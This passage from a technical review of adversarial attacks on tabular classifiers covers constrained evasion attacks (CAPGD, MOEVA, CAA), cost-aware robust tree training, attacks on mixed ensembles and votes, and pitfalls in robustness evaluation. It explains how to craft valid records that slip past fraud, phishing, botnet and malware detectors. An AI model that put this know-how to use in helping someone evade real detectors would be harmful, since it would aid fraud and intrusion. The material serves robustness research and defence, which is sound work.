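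To measure detectability, the researchers trained two anomaly detectors on ordinary records from each class and checked each altered record against the class the target model had assigned it. The detectors wrongly flagged less than 5% of ordinary records. On the Twitter data, the better detector caught every record from the Boundary Attack but at most about 20% of those from transfer attacks that used important features. On the intensive-care data, it caught 95–97% of the Boundary Attack records and less than 30% of the transfer attack records. HopSkipJump was harder to detect than the Boundary Attack, with 20–30% of its records caught on the intensive-care data.

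Abnormal SHAP values were a less consistent sign of an attack. On the video data, up to 90% of the transferred records that fooled one boosted model had one, compared with 5–9% for the query attacks. These figures cover only successful attacks, and the study tested no neural networks as targets, so it can't show whether trees resist transfer better than networks.

### When a failed transfer is informative

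On the Twitter data, random feature selection fooled the surrogate on 98.9% of records but LightGBM on only 7.7%. Choosing features by their importance in a random forest fooled the surrogate equally often and raised the success rate against LightGBM to 84.1%. LightGBM was the same in both tests, so the first attack failed mostly because it used poorly chosen features, and its low success rate could have been mistaken for robustness.

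A failed transfer, like any failed attack, gives no lower bound on the minimal evasion distance. If the attack fooled the surrogate, the failure is at most evidence that the target resists attackers with similar data, surrogates and methods. The evidence is stronger if the same inputs fool other models of the target's kind, which shows that the attack can work on such models, and if attacks built on several different surrogates also fail against the target. After a defender retrains the target, the attacker should get a chance to build new inputs.

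Researchers who have the target's model file can measure its robustness more directly. For a tree ensemble, they can run Leaf Tuple or the integer program. If either finds a small change to an input that fools the model, the model is vulnerable to that change, even if every transferred attack failed. Transfer tests are still useful for estimating what an outsider could do and for checking whether two models fail on the same altered inputs.

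## Attacks restricted to valid and affordable changes

Most of the attacks described so far let the attacker change any feature in either direction, provided the change stays within a norm budget. With tabular data, this can produce a record that could never exist, and a monitoring system may reject it. Robust accuracy under these attacks therefore poorly predicts how well a model would withstand attackers who must submit valid records.

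### Why a small change can be impossible

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists the rules that valid records must obey in four datasets. In the credit data, a loan runs for either 36 or 60 months. Raising the term from 36 to 38 months is a small change, but no 38-month loan exists. The lender controls 19 of the features, so a borrower can't change them. Some features must also agree with one another. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

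In the botnet data, no packet can hold more than 1,500 bytes. For example, a network-flow record might have three features: packets sent (0 to 100), bytes sent (0 to 150,000), and mean bytes per packet (0 to 1,500). The model rescales each feature to between 0 and 1.

| | Original | L∞ attack | Five extra packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Bytes sent | 28,000 | 35,500 | 28,500 |
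| Mean bytes per packet, as recorded | 1,400 | 1,475 | 1,140 |
| Bytes divided by packets | 1,400 | 2,367 | 1,140 |
| L∞ size of the change | | 0.05 | 0.173 |

The L∞ attacker has a budget of 0.05 and shifts all three features by the full amount. The resulting record has 2,367 bytes per packet, which is over the limit and doesn't match the recorded mean, so no traffic could produce it.

In the last column, the attacker sends five extra packets of 100 bytes each. This is easy to do, but it lowers the mean by 260 bytes, or 0.173 of its range, which exceeds the same norm budget that allows an impossible change.

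Many studies leave such rules out. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 33 of 53 attack studies considered which features an attacker can change. Only 13 also accounted for both the structure of individual features and the relations between features.

### Linear rules in the integer program

The integer program for tree ensembles can take in many of these rules and still return an exact answer. Its original variables record only which side of each threshold a feature is on, but a rule that links two features needs their actual values. The attacker therefore adds a variable for each feature and ties it to the splits. Let n be the number of packets and b the number of bytes, and let p be 1 if a tree's test "at most 22 packets" is true. The constraints are

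$$n \le 22 + 78(1-p), \qquad n \ge 23(1-p), \qquad b \le 1500\,n.$$

The first two constraints keep n between 0 and 22 if p is 1, and between 23 and 100 if p is 0. The third limits packet size. To keep a feature unchanged, the attacker sets its variable equal to the original value.

The mean is harder because it equals b divided by n, and a linear program can't include one variable divided by another. Fixing n makes the relation linear, so an attacker who can send between 20 and 25 packets can solve six programs, one for each value of n, and keep the best answer.

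### Penalties and repairs in CAPGD

Gradient attacks on networks handle rules less strictly. An earlier method, Constrained Projected Gradient Descent (CPGD), turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. The penalty for a = b is |a − b|, and for a ≤ b it is max(0, a − b). If a record must obey two rules, their penalties add up. If either rule is enough, the smaller penalty counts. The attack then runs PGD to maximise

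$$L(x) - \sum_k \mathrm{penalty}_k(x),$$

where L is the network's loss. For the impossible flow record, the penalty is 867 for exceeding the packet limit and 892 for the wrong mean, both in bytes per packet.

CPGD rarely succeeds. On a TabTransformer that detects phishing addresses, it lowered accuracy only from 93.6% to 91.9%. Simonetto and colleagues' attack, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), lowered accuracy to 10.9%. CAPGD starts with long steps, halves them when the loss stops improving, and carries some of each step into the next. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

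It also repairs the record after every step. Penalties bring each equation closer to holding but seldom make it hold exactly, so the repair sets the feature on the left of each equation to the value of the right-hand side. If a step raises the flow to 25 packets and 28,500 bytes but leaves the mean at 1,400, the repair sets the mean to 1,140. This can take the record over the budget, and the next projection then shrinks the change again and may break the equation. The repair also doesn't guarantee that the record obeys the other relations.

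When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair, the attack became clearly weaker only on the credit data, where TabNet's accuracy under attack rose from 6.3% to 30.4%.

### Evolutionary search with MOEVA

MOEVA, which some of the same researchers published before CAPGD, doesn't use gradients, so it works on tree ensembles too. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered records and creates new ones by combining and mutating them. It scores each record on how close the model is to misclassifying it, how far it is from the original, and how badly it breaks the rules. Records that score well stay in the population for the next generation.

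With Simonetto and colleagues' settings, MOEVA produces 100 new records in each of 100 generations, so it evaluates the model about 10,000 times for each record it attacks. By comparison, Rajhans and Khawarey gave Square Attack 150 queries in their tests on trees.

Running the evolutionary search for longer doesn't always help. On the credit data, TabTransformer's accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 10.5% when the search ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100. Simonetto and colleagues argue that the search discarded valid evading records while trading off its three goals. With a population ten times as large, more generations increased the success rate. Saving every evading record as soon as it appears would be a simpler remedy.

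### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. Across all the models and datasets compared, only CAPGD found evasions for 477 records, and only MOEVA found them for another 953. CAA was up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone because CAPGD is fast and handles the easy records.

The 2024 tests used an L2 budget of 0.5 on five kinds of network. They attacked only the class that matters most in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or patients who died. These are some of the percentages still classified correctly:

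| Network and data | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, phishing | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| VIME, credit | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG, intensive care | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| TabNet, botnet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLN, botnet | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

CAA gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset.

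On the botnet data, CAPGD didn't fool any of the five networks on any record. The dataset's 360 rules include two equations that each involve 90 features. With only the packet-size rules enforced, the attack lowered TabNet's accuracy to 31.4% and VIME's to 0.0%. So the networks have useful gradients, but following them leads to invalid records. As with the flat steps of a tree ensemble, evading records exist but a gradient attack doesn't reach them.

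Running the search for 1,000 generations instead of 100 also cut RLN's accuracy under CAA from 94.0% to 0.0%, although RLN had looked robust in the table. The accuracy of TabTransformer and STG stayed at about 95%.

The same three researchers, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), then built a benchmark around CAA. *TabularBench* covers more than 200 networks on five datasets, with and without adversarial training and synthetic data, but no tree ensembles. Among networks with ordinary training, robustness against attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness against attacks that obeyed them, so unconstrained attacks can't be used to rank these networks by their robustness to valid ones.

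Adversarial training usually helped. For example, it raised TabNet's accuracy under CAA on the phishing data from 11.0% to 91.8%. But attacking only one class can make a useless model look robust. In the CAA paper, five networks trained with altered and synthetic records had a robust accuracy of 100%, three of them on the intensive-care data. A model that predicted death for every patient in that data would also score 100%, so these results should be reported with the accuracy on the other class.

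*CaFA* (2025) also limits the cost of its changes, and it uses rules that an attacker can mine from data rather than get from an expert. It found valid evading records more often than CPGD and a version of MOEVA did. Its targets were ordinary networks and TabNets.

### Attackers with a cost budget

A valid change may still be too expensive to make. In 2019, two groups built attackers' costs into the training of tree ensembles.

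*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese et al., 2019) describes an attacker by a list of rewriting rules and a total budget. Each rule specifies a feature, the values to which it applies, the amount the attacker may add, and how much of the budget each use takes. For example, one rule could let the attacker add up to five packets to a flow for 1 unit of budget, and another could add up to ten seconds to its duration for 2 units. With a budget of 3, the attacker could add up to 15 packets, or up to five packets and ten seconds. The attacker can't lower the packet count unless a rule allows it. But each rule checks and changes only one feature, so the rules can't keep the byte count consistent with the packet count.

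An attacker with the model file can search these options exhaustively. A tree ensemble's score is constant between thresholds, so the attacker only needs to try one value in each interval and the ends of each rule's range.

The training method, TREANT, sorts the training records at each possible split into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the two leaf values that minimise the loss if the attacker makes the most damaging choice for every record. In Calzavara and colleagues' seven-record example, an ordinary split has a squared loss of 2 without an attack and 5 under attack, compared with 3.7 under attack for TREANT's split.

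Growing the tree further can undo this gain. In the same example, a carelessly chosen second split gives the attacker a better option and raises the loss to 3.75. TREANT therefore adds constraints to later splits so that the attacker's earlier choice remains the best, and the loss falls to 3. On three real datasets, TREANT's area under the ROC curve under the strongest attack was about 10% to 20% higher than that of earlier robust training methods.

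One of those earlier methods, L∞ training, usually increased exact evasion distances in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but Calzavara and colleagues found the trees it produced very easy to evade. The findings are compatible because Calzavara and colleagues' attacker follows rules that each use up part of an attack budget, rather than staying within an L∞ limit.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler model of cost. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and lower-cost changes are allowed a wider range. The two directions often differ in cost. For example, removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Costs also differ between features. A spammer can buy a new domain name for less than the price of renting a new server.

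During training, their algorithm considers which records could cross each possible split within these ranges and assigns each one to the side that makes the split look worse. To measure the result, they changed the integer program's objective to the total cost of the changes, based on expert ratings rather than money. In detecting spam links on Twitter, the cost of evading the best of their 19 models was 10.6 times that of evading an ordinarily trained one. Allowing wider ranges during training generally lowered accuracy and didn't always make the model more robust.

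### Changes that spread to derived features

A fraudster chooses the amount and time of a payment, but a fraud detector also looks at features such as the card's total spending over the past hour. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack, built for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, that changes only the raw fields and then updates the features that depend on them. If a card's hourly total is 1,200 and the current payment is 100, lowering the payment to 50 lowers the total to 1,150.

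Editing derived features directly would be much less realistic. Raising a card's 24-hour transaction count from 5 to 12 would require moving seven other transactions into that period, which would change other totals.

Melo and colleagues set the price of each change after interviewing fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of the payment | up to 18 |
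| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Entirely new card | 49 |

With a budget of 30, a fraudster can change the amount and the network details but can't switch cards.

The attacks targeted a LightGBM model trained on online card payments. Random search succeeded on 20% to 80% of the frauds it attacked, depending on the budget. A greedy search, which tries every feature and keeps the best single change, did better at nearly every budget. Training on attacked payments prevented performance losses of about 30% under moderate attacks, but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

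Recomputing every total after a change of time would have been slow, so Melo and colleagues estimated many of them. This may have left some altered records slightly inconsistent. The study didn't include a neural network, so it can't show whether derived features protect neural networks and tree ensembles equally well.

### Does the ranking of networks and trees change?

Validity rules only take options away from the attacker, so a model's true robust accuracy can't fall when they apply. The ranking changes if one kind of model gains more than the other. The three trees and the single neuron from the first example show that either can. These are the minimal L∞ distances from (0.50, 0.50):

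| Rule | Three trees | One neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| x2 can't change | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| x1 can't change | no evasion | 0.20 |
| x1 + x2 must stay at 1 | 0.20 | no evasion |

The trees are easier to evade than the neuron when the attacker can change both features freely. If x1 is fixed, the trees become harder to evade because no change to x2 can flip enough votes. If the two features must add up to 1, the neuron's score doesn't change because it depends only on their sum, but the attacker can still evade the trees by lowering x1 to 0.30 and raising x2 to 0.70.

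The closest real comparison is in an appendix to the CAA paper, where Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA on random forests and XGBoost under the same rules and budget as the networks. The table gives the percentages still classified correctly:

| Data | Random forest | XGBoost | Five networks, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 52.7 | 27.3 | 17.5, 18.2, 23.6, 56.5, 58.2 |
| Credit | 22.3 | 9.1 | 0.8, 0.8, 10.7, 24.1, 55.4 |
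| Botnet | 92.2 | 76.3 | 0.0, 40.8, 94.0, 95.3, 95.3 |
| Intensive care | 5.2 | 38.0 | 13.9, 59.2, 59.4, 67.7, 68.8 |

The tree ensembles rank in the middle on the first three datasets and near the bottom on the fourth. The differences between networks are larger than any consistent difference between networks and trees.

Some of these figures are far too high. Valid adversarial records crafted against one of the networks lowered the forest's accuracy on the credit data to 5.3%. The direct attack had left it at 22.3%, so it missed many evasions. VIME's accuracy on the same data fell from 24.1% to 2.4% when CAPGD was added to the attack. Simonetto and colleagues also didn't attack the trees without the constraints, so their results don't show whether the constraints changed the ranking.

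Studies from 2025 and 2026 don't settle the question either. In Djilani and colleagues' tests with CAA on the phishing data, XGBoost ranked between TabTransformer and the two foundation models. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* found the trees more robust but didn't test attacks without the rules. *FraudBench* didn't test attacks that followed the rules on XGBoost alone.

The missing experiment would attack a network and a tree ensemble on the same data, each with and without the rules. It would use the integer program on the trees and CAA on the networks, with CAA run for enough generations that the results stop falling. Most of the rules in the phishing, botnet and intensive-care datasets are linear or simple "if" statements, so the integer program could express them, although large ensembles might take too long to solve.

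## Measuring the loss for each member of a mixed ensemble

The members of a mixed ensemble do the same task on the same records, so the operator can attack each member separately and compare the results. A member's loss is the drop in its accuracy under attack, RA(0) − RA(ε), where RA(ε) is its robust accuracy at attack budget ε. These losses are comparable only if every member faces the same inputs, budget and limits on what the attacker may change.

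Scaling is the easiest of these conditions to get wrong because members often preprocess records differently. Suppose a network divides a byte count by its standard deviation of 10,000, while a forest uses the raw count. If the tester applies a budget of 0.3 to each model's preprocessed input, the attacker can change the count by 3,000 bytes against the network but by only 0.3 bytes against the forest. The tester should alter the record before preprocessing and state the budget in one set of units.

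### Two runs of attacks

With these conditions fixed, the tester attacks every member twice:

1. Run one query attack on all members, with the same number of queries per input.
2. Run the strongest available attack on each member, using its gradients or its trees.

Square Attack is a good choice for the first run when there are two classes. It checks only whether a change moved the score in the right direction, so it works the same way on probabilities and raw scores, as long as rounding doesn't hide small differences. The tester should record results at several query counts, because one member may be more robust after 100 queries and another after 10,000. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) does this by plotting accuracy or median distance against the number of queries.

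The second run needs different attacks for different members:

| Member | Attacks | If every attack fails on an input |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | PGD with several losses, random restarts and steps long enough to reach the budget, then Square Attack | An evading input may still exist |
| Tree ensemble | The integer program, with Leaf Tuple or Veritas where the solver runs out of time | No evading input exists if the solver finished. Otherwise one may |

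If the attacker must obey validity rules, the tester has to build them into all of these searches.

The first run compares how hard each member is to attack when the attacker has the same access to all of them. The second estimates the worst-case loss, and the two can differ widely. On Zhang and colleagues' boosted digits model, HopSkipJump needed an average change of 0.117, while the exact minimum was 0.014. With a budget of 0.05, such a member could do well in the first run and lose nearly all its accuracy in the second, so its protection would depend on attackers not getting the model file.

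If a query attack does better than a white-box attack, the test is likely faulty. An attacker who knows the model's internals can also send queries, so the strongest white-box attack should never do worse than the query attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, treats a query attack that beats a gradient attack as strong evidence of gradient masking. It recommends looking at the inputs on which only the query attack succeeded.

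The guidelines also suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate still rises, and checking that a larger perturbation budget never lowers it. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every input. This last check needs care on tabular data, because if the attacker can't change certain features, there may be no evading input at any distance.

These checks catch real mistakes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examines a defence called SABRE, whose original tests reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. The same tests reported 30% accuracy for a rival defence, training on PGD inputs, when the figure should have been above 90%. A comparison can therefore be wrong because either model was handled carelessly.

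### Combining attacks input by input

When several attacks target one member, an input counts as lost if any of them succeeds, as in AutoAttack. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling and shows why reporting only the best single attack is not enough. If each of 100 attacks fools a model on a different one of 100 inputs, the best single attack has an error rate of 1%, but an attacker who tries them all causes an error on every input.

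It is more useful to record the smallest successful change than a simple success or failure. For attacks that need a fixed budget, the tester can search for the smallest budget that works on each input, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does with a binary search. Here is an invented example with five inputs and a maximum budget of 0.30:

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller change |
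|---|---|---|---|
| 1, misclassified from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 3 | none found | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.24 | none found | 0.24 |
| 5 | none found | none found | none found |
| Robustness Index | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The last row gives the Robustness Index (RI), calculated with the earlier formula. With exact attacks, the RI is the mean of the evasion distances, each capped at the maximum budget, divided by that budget. This is because each input adds to the area under the accuracy curve only until the budget reaches its evasion distance. Here the combined distances after capping are 0, 0.06, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.15 and the maximum budget is 0.30, so the RI is 0.5.

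Recording distances also avoids a small error from measuring accuracy at only a few budgets. If accuracies at ten evenly spaced budgets were joined by straight lines, a model whose boundary almost touched every input would have an RI of 0.056 instead of nearly zero.

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks before committing to one. Goodfellow notes that this may not hold if the service bans accounts that seem to be experimenting, or if the attacker has little time. In the equal-access run, the tester should therefore count the queries from every attack tried, so two attacks with 500 queries each use 1,000.

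Each member should also be tested on the evading inputs found for the other members. This takes one prediction per input and can make the estimate of the member's loss more accurate, but never less. It also shows which inputs several members misclassify, which matters because the ensemble combines their votes.

### The published phishing figures

Rajhans and Khawarey's phishing results show what this procedure adds. The table below takes the lowest RI for each model in their main results and divides it by the model's accuracy before any attack:

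| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Lowest RI | Attack | RI ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.857 | 0.610 | FGSM | 0.71 |
| Random forest | 0.977 | 0.793 | Square Attack | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.362 | Square Attack | 0.37 |

The division removes the inputs a model got wrong from the start and leaves the average capped distance of the rest. It cuts the gap between the forest and the network from 0.18 to 0.10, so nearly half of the original gap came from the network's lower accuracy.

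The adjusted figures still describe different inputs for each model. The network's figure leaves out the 14% of inputs that it misclassified. These may be the hardest ones, so omitting them could make the network look better than it is. A tester who has the results for each input should also report the average over the inputs that every member classifies correctly.

Even then, these figures wouldn't support a ranking, because each is only an upper bound and the attacks on the network and the trees were different. Showing that the forest is more robust than the network requires a lower bound for the forest that exceeds an upper bound for the network. For example, if the integer program proved that the forest's adjusted RI was at least 0.75, the network's upper bound of 0.71 would be enough to show that the forest is more robust on those inputs.

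The network's figure is also uncertain. In the paper's test of PGD step sizes, the same network has an RI of 0.677 under FGSM, which would raise its adjusted figure to 0.79, almost level with the forest. Rajhans and Khawarey say the results differ because the main results used 300 test inputs and the step-size test used all of them. But in describing the experiment, they say that FGSM and PGD always ran on the full test set.

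On UNSW-NB15, the same division gives 0.89 for the network, 0.19 for the forest and 0.31 for XGBoost. The network now appears to do much better than the forest, but this ranking is just as unreliable because the attacks were unequal.

Published averages also can't be used to combine the attacks input by input. If the three query attacks on the phishing forest had used the same inputs, their combined RI would be between 0.559 and 0.793. The higher value assumes that Square Attack found the smallest change on every input, and the lower value assumes that each attack broke different inputs, so the losses add up. For XGBoost, the range would be 0.033 to 0.362. Finding the true values within these ranges requires the results for individual inputs.

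### Sampling error

Test inputs are a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different result. For an accuracy p measured on n inputs, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points for the 300 inputs that Rajhans and Khawarey used for ZOO and Square Attack, and ±9 for the 120 they used for HopSkipJump. Reducing it to ±3 points would take about 1,070 inputs. The margin for RI is no larger than the margin for an accuracy of the same value, because each input contributes a number between 0 and 1.

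On the phishing forest, HopSkipJump's RI was 0.805 and Square Attack's was 0.793, a difference far too small to show which attack was stronger. The network's two FGSM figures differ by 0.067, slightly more than one would expect from choosing 300 inputs at random.

Using the same inputs for every member makes comparisons more precise, because only the inputs on which two members differ affect the result. Suppose 300 inputs include 36 that only the first member misclassifies under attack and 18 that only the second does. The second member's robust accuracy is then 6 points higher, with a margin of error of about ±5 points. If the two members had been tested on separate samples of 300 inputs and each had an accuracy near 50%, the margin would be ±8 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

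These margins cover only the choice of test inputs. Retraining the members with different random seeds shows how much the results depend on training. Neither changing the test inputs nor retraining corrects for a weak attack, because an attack that always misses nearby evading inputs will repeat the same misleading result.

### Gradients for an LSTM, noise for XGBoost

Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, attacked an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, and an XGBoost model. They had 1,000 insurance records and set aside 200 for testing. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.5:

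| Model | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.750 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.297 | 0.295 |
| XGBoost | 0.814 | not run | not run | not run | 0.07 |

Pang and Li didn't run gradient attacks on XGBoost because it has no gradients, so three of the four attacks can't be used to compare the two models. They could have run more query attacks on both, such as the version of ZOO in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library they used.

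Despite their name, the noise results are fairly close to an equal-access test, because both models faced the same query attack. The attack draws a random change, keeps it if accuracy falls, and repeats until it succeeds. But it has no fixed number of queries, so XGBoost's lower accuracy doesn't show that evading it took fewer queries.

The LSTM's results are suspicious because a gradient attack should beat a random search, but all four attacks ended within 0.003 of one another. The budget may have been so large that every attack reached the same limit, for instance because the LSTM gave all altered claims the same label. Pang and Li also tested budgets from 0.05 upwards, and smaller budgets are better for telling attacks apart. Accuracies on 200 claims are multiples of 0.005, so figures such as 0.294 and 0.814 must be averages over several runs or come from a different set of claims.

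Their own attack uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce realistic data while another learns to tell it from real data. It reduced the accuracy of both models to 0.01. However, the attack builds claims from random numbers instead of altering real ones, so there is no original claim to measure a distance from. It is also easy to find some input that a fraud detector accepts, since any ordinary claim will usually do. The result therefore doesn't show how far a claim must be changed to evade each model, or the loss when changes are limited to a budget.

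### Loan defaults that the attack made easier to detect

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* has the opposite problem, because some of its models did better under attack. The study tested a logistic regression, a network and a transformer on Lending Club loans, and didn't include any tree ensembles. Its main measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen repaid loan a better score than a randomly chosen default. These are the transformer's results:

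| Training | Test records | AUC | Defaults caught | Repaid loans recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 0.905 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| Ordinary | FGSM | 0.868 | 0.656 | 0.840 |
| With FGSM records | Unaltered | 0.901 | 0.684 | 0.886 |
| With FGSM records | FGSM | 0.980 | 0.944 | 0.886 |
| With FGSM records | PGD | 0.980 | 0.945 | 0.886 |
| With FGSM records | DeepFool | 0.894 | 0.646 | 0.886 |

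The cause is apparently that these attacks altered only the defaults. For each version of the transformer, the share of repaid loans that it recognised (last column) didn't change under any of the attacks. They were designed to make a loan look repaid, so there was no need to alter loans that really had been.

The number of flagged loans supports this. The FGSM-trained transformer flagged 14,156 loans as defaults on unaltered data and 17,366 under FGSM, an increase of 3,210. The test set contained roughly 12,300 defaults, and the model caught 26 percentage points more of them under the attack, or about 3,200 loans. Nearly all of the additional flags were therefore on true defaults.

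In such a test, every altered record has the same label, so a model that learns to recognise altered records can flag them all and be right every time. One fifth of the training records were altered, which gave the transformer plenty of examples to learn from.

The alterations may also have been easy to spot. The attacks could change an applicant's income and debts by up to a tenth of each feature's range. In the raw data, a tenth of the income range is about $870,000, while the median income is $64,000. The researchers removed extreme values before scaling, so the actual limit was smaller, but the changes could still have produced unusual applicants.

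The researchers say that the model learns to recognise a shift of fixed size, but they still count the higher scores as robustness. An applicant who is going to default could submit an honest application without that shift, and the model would then catch 68.4% of defaults instead of 94.4%.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes a related effect called label leaking. An image network trained on FGSM inputs classified new FGSM inputs more accurately than unaltered ones, because it had learned to infer the true label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with an iterative attack, or one that didn't use the true label.

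In the credit study, the effect persists under PGD. The attacks could change only a few features, which limited the varied changes that Kurakin and colleagues thought make iterative attacks leak less. If the signs of the slopes stay the same, PGD's 40 steps end at the same point as FGSM's single step. The signs never change for a logistic regression, and the two attacks gave identical results in every test of that model.

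Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the model's predicted label instead of the true one, but that wouldn't remove this leak if the attack still altered only defaults. It isn't a complete remedy for images either, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack didn't use true labels. The paper suggests that after training on one-step attacks, a small step along the gradient's sign can reduce the loss instead of raising it.

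A network can also do well against the attack used in training but very badly against another. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a network trained on a one-step attack was more than 90% accurate under that attack but 18.0% accurate under 20 steps of PGD.

The credit researchers repeated their study on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, and found the same pattern. A network trained with FGSM records had an AUC of 0.705 on unaltered loans and 0.811 under FGSM. They think training on DeepFool records, unlike training on FGSM records, does strengthen the decision boundary, because DeepFool makes smaller changes. But the Lending Club logistic regression trained on DeepFool records also had a higher AUC under FGSM (0.918) than on unaltered loans (0.901).

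The input-by-input rule removes much of this illusion if the unaltered record counts as one of the attacks, because a default then counts as caught only if the model flags every version of it. By this rule, the transformer trained with FGSM records catches at most 64.6% of defaults and the ordinarily trained one at most 50.5%, their respective results under DeepFool. Training with FGSM records may have helped, but by much less than the 94.4% suggests. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the study's appendix gives the corresponding DeepFool figures as 68.7% and 60.2%.

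Altering some of the repaid loans in the same way would test for the leak directly. If the transformer had learned to detect the alteration, it would flag those loans too, and the share of repaid loans it classified correctly would fall well below 88.6%.

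## Attacking the combined vote of a mixed ensemble

A mixed ensemble usually combines its members' answers into one label. In majority voting, the label with the most votes wins. In soft voting, the members' probabilities are averaged and the average is compared with a cutoff, usually 0.5. The attacker has to make the combined label wrong, and the members' separate losses don't determine how hard that is.

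### From the members' losses to the vote's loss

Suppose three members receive the same 10 altered inputs and each misclassifies 4 of them. The majority vote fails on every input that at least two members misclassify. It fails on at most 6 inputs, when the 12 errors fall in pairs, and on at least 1, when all three members err on one input and the other nine errors fall on nine different inputs. The vote may therefore do much better than its members or noticeably worse.

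*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) shows that, in general, a majority vote's error rate can't exceed twice its members' average, and that some ensembles reach this limit. For three members the limit is 1.5 times the average, which gives the 6.

Voting often makes evasion harder. In *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on detectors of vulnerable code evaded three neural networks 33%, 53% and 36% of the time, but evaded their majority vote only 17% of the time. If all three received the same altered programs, the vote's evasion rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 61%, by the arithmetic above. However, the vote also raised many false alarms, and flagging more code in itself makes a detector harder to evade.

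If the tester attacked each member separately, the lower limit falls to 0 of the 10 inputs, because two members may be fooled on the same input but not by the same change. The upper limit is still 6 if the separate attacks found every input on which each member can be fooled within the budget, because any change that makes the vote wrong also fools two members. If the attacks missed some of those inputs, the vote could fail on more than 6.

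Soft voting allows a wider range of error counts, because one member can decide the result. Suppose three members put the probability that an input is malicious at 0.02, 0.70 and 0.70. Two of them would flag it, but the average is 0.47, so the input passes. With the same 4 errors per member, a soft vote could fail on anywhere from 0 to all 10 inputs.

Once one member's probability is close to 0, the other two must average more than 0.75 for the input to stay flagged. The member that returns the most extreme probabilities therefore has the most influence. An attacker can often push a network's probability close to 0, but a random forest that averages its trees' votes gets there only if nearly all the trees agree.

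### One change that fools two members

The three trees and the single neuron from the earlier examples show when combining models helps. Suppose a system lets an input through only if both models do. The input is again (0.50, 0.50), and the second tree either returns +1 for high values of x2, as in the original example, or returns +1 for values up to 0.58, as in the transfer example. These are the minimal L∞ distances:

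| Second tree returns +1 when | Trees alone | Neuron alone | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 is above 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| x2 is at most 0.58 | just over 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the first row, lowering both features works against both models, so adding the trees to the neuron does not help the defender. In the second row, the smallest successful attack on the trees raises x2, while the smallest on the neuron lowers it. The attacker has to lower x1 to 0.30 instead, a change twice as large as either model requires alone.

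An attack on a majority vote of three models must fool at least two of them, so the ensemble's minimal evasion distance is never shorter than that of the second-easiest model to fool. It can be much longer, but only if changes in different directions fool different models.

### How to attack the whole

The gradient of a soft vote is the average of its members' gradients. Tree ensembles contribute zero gradient, so PGD on the soft vote follows only the smooth members' gradients and doesn't account for how the trees' outputs will change. If the ensemble uses a majority vote instead, its output has no useful gradient.

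The simplest remedy is to query the combined output. Square Attack can use a soft vote's average probability, which reflects changes in every member's output, and a decision-based attack can use the final label. These queries also test any filters in front of the vote.

An attacker with the model files can build a smooth surrogate for the trees. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace each test of whether feature x exceeds a threshold v with a gradual switch:

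$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-v)/w}}.$$

The input goes partly down both branches, with weight q on one and 1 − q on the other. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of its leaf. The width w is the feature's standard deviation times a "temperature" that the attacker chooses. Here is the effect on the original three trees at (0.50, 0.50), where the true score is 3:

| Width w | Smoothed score | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 |
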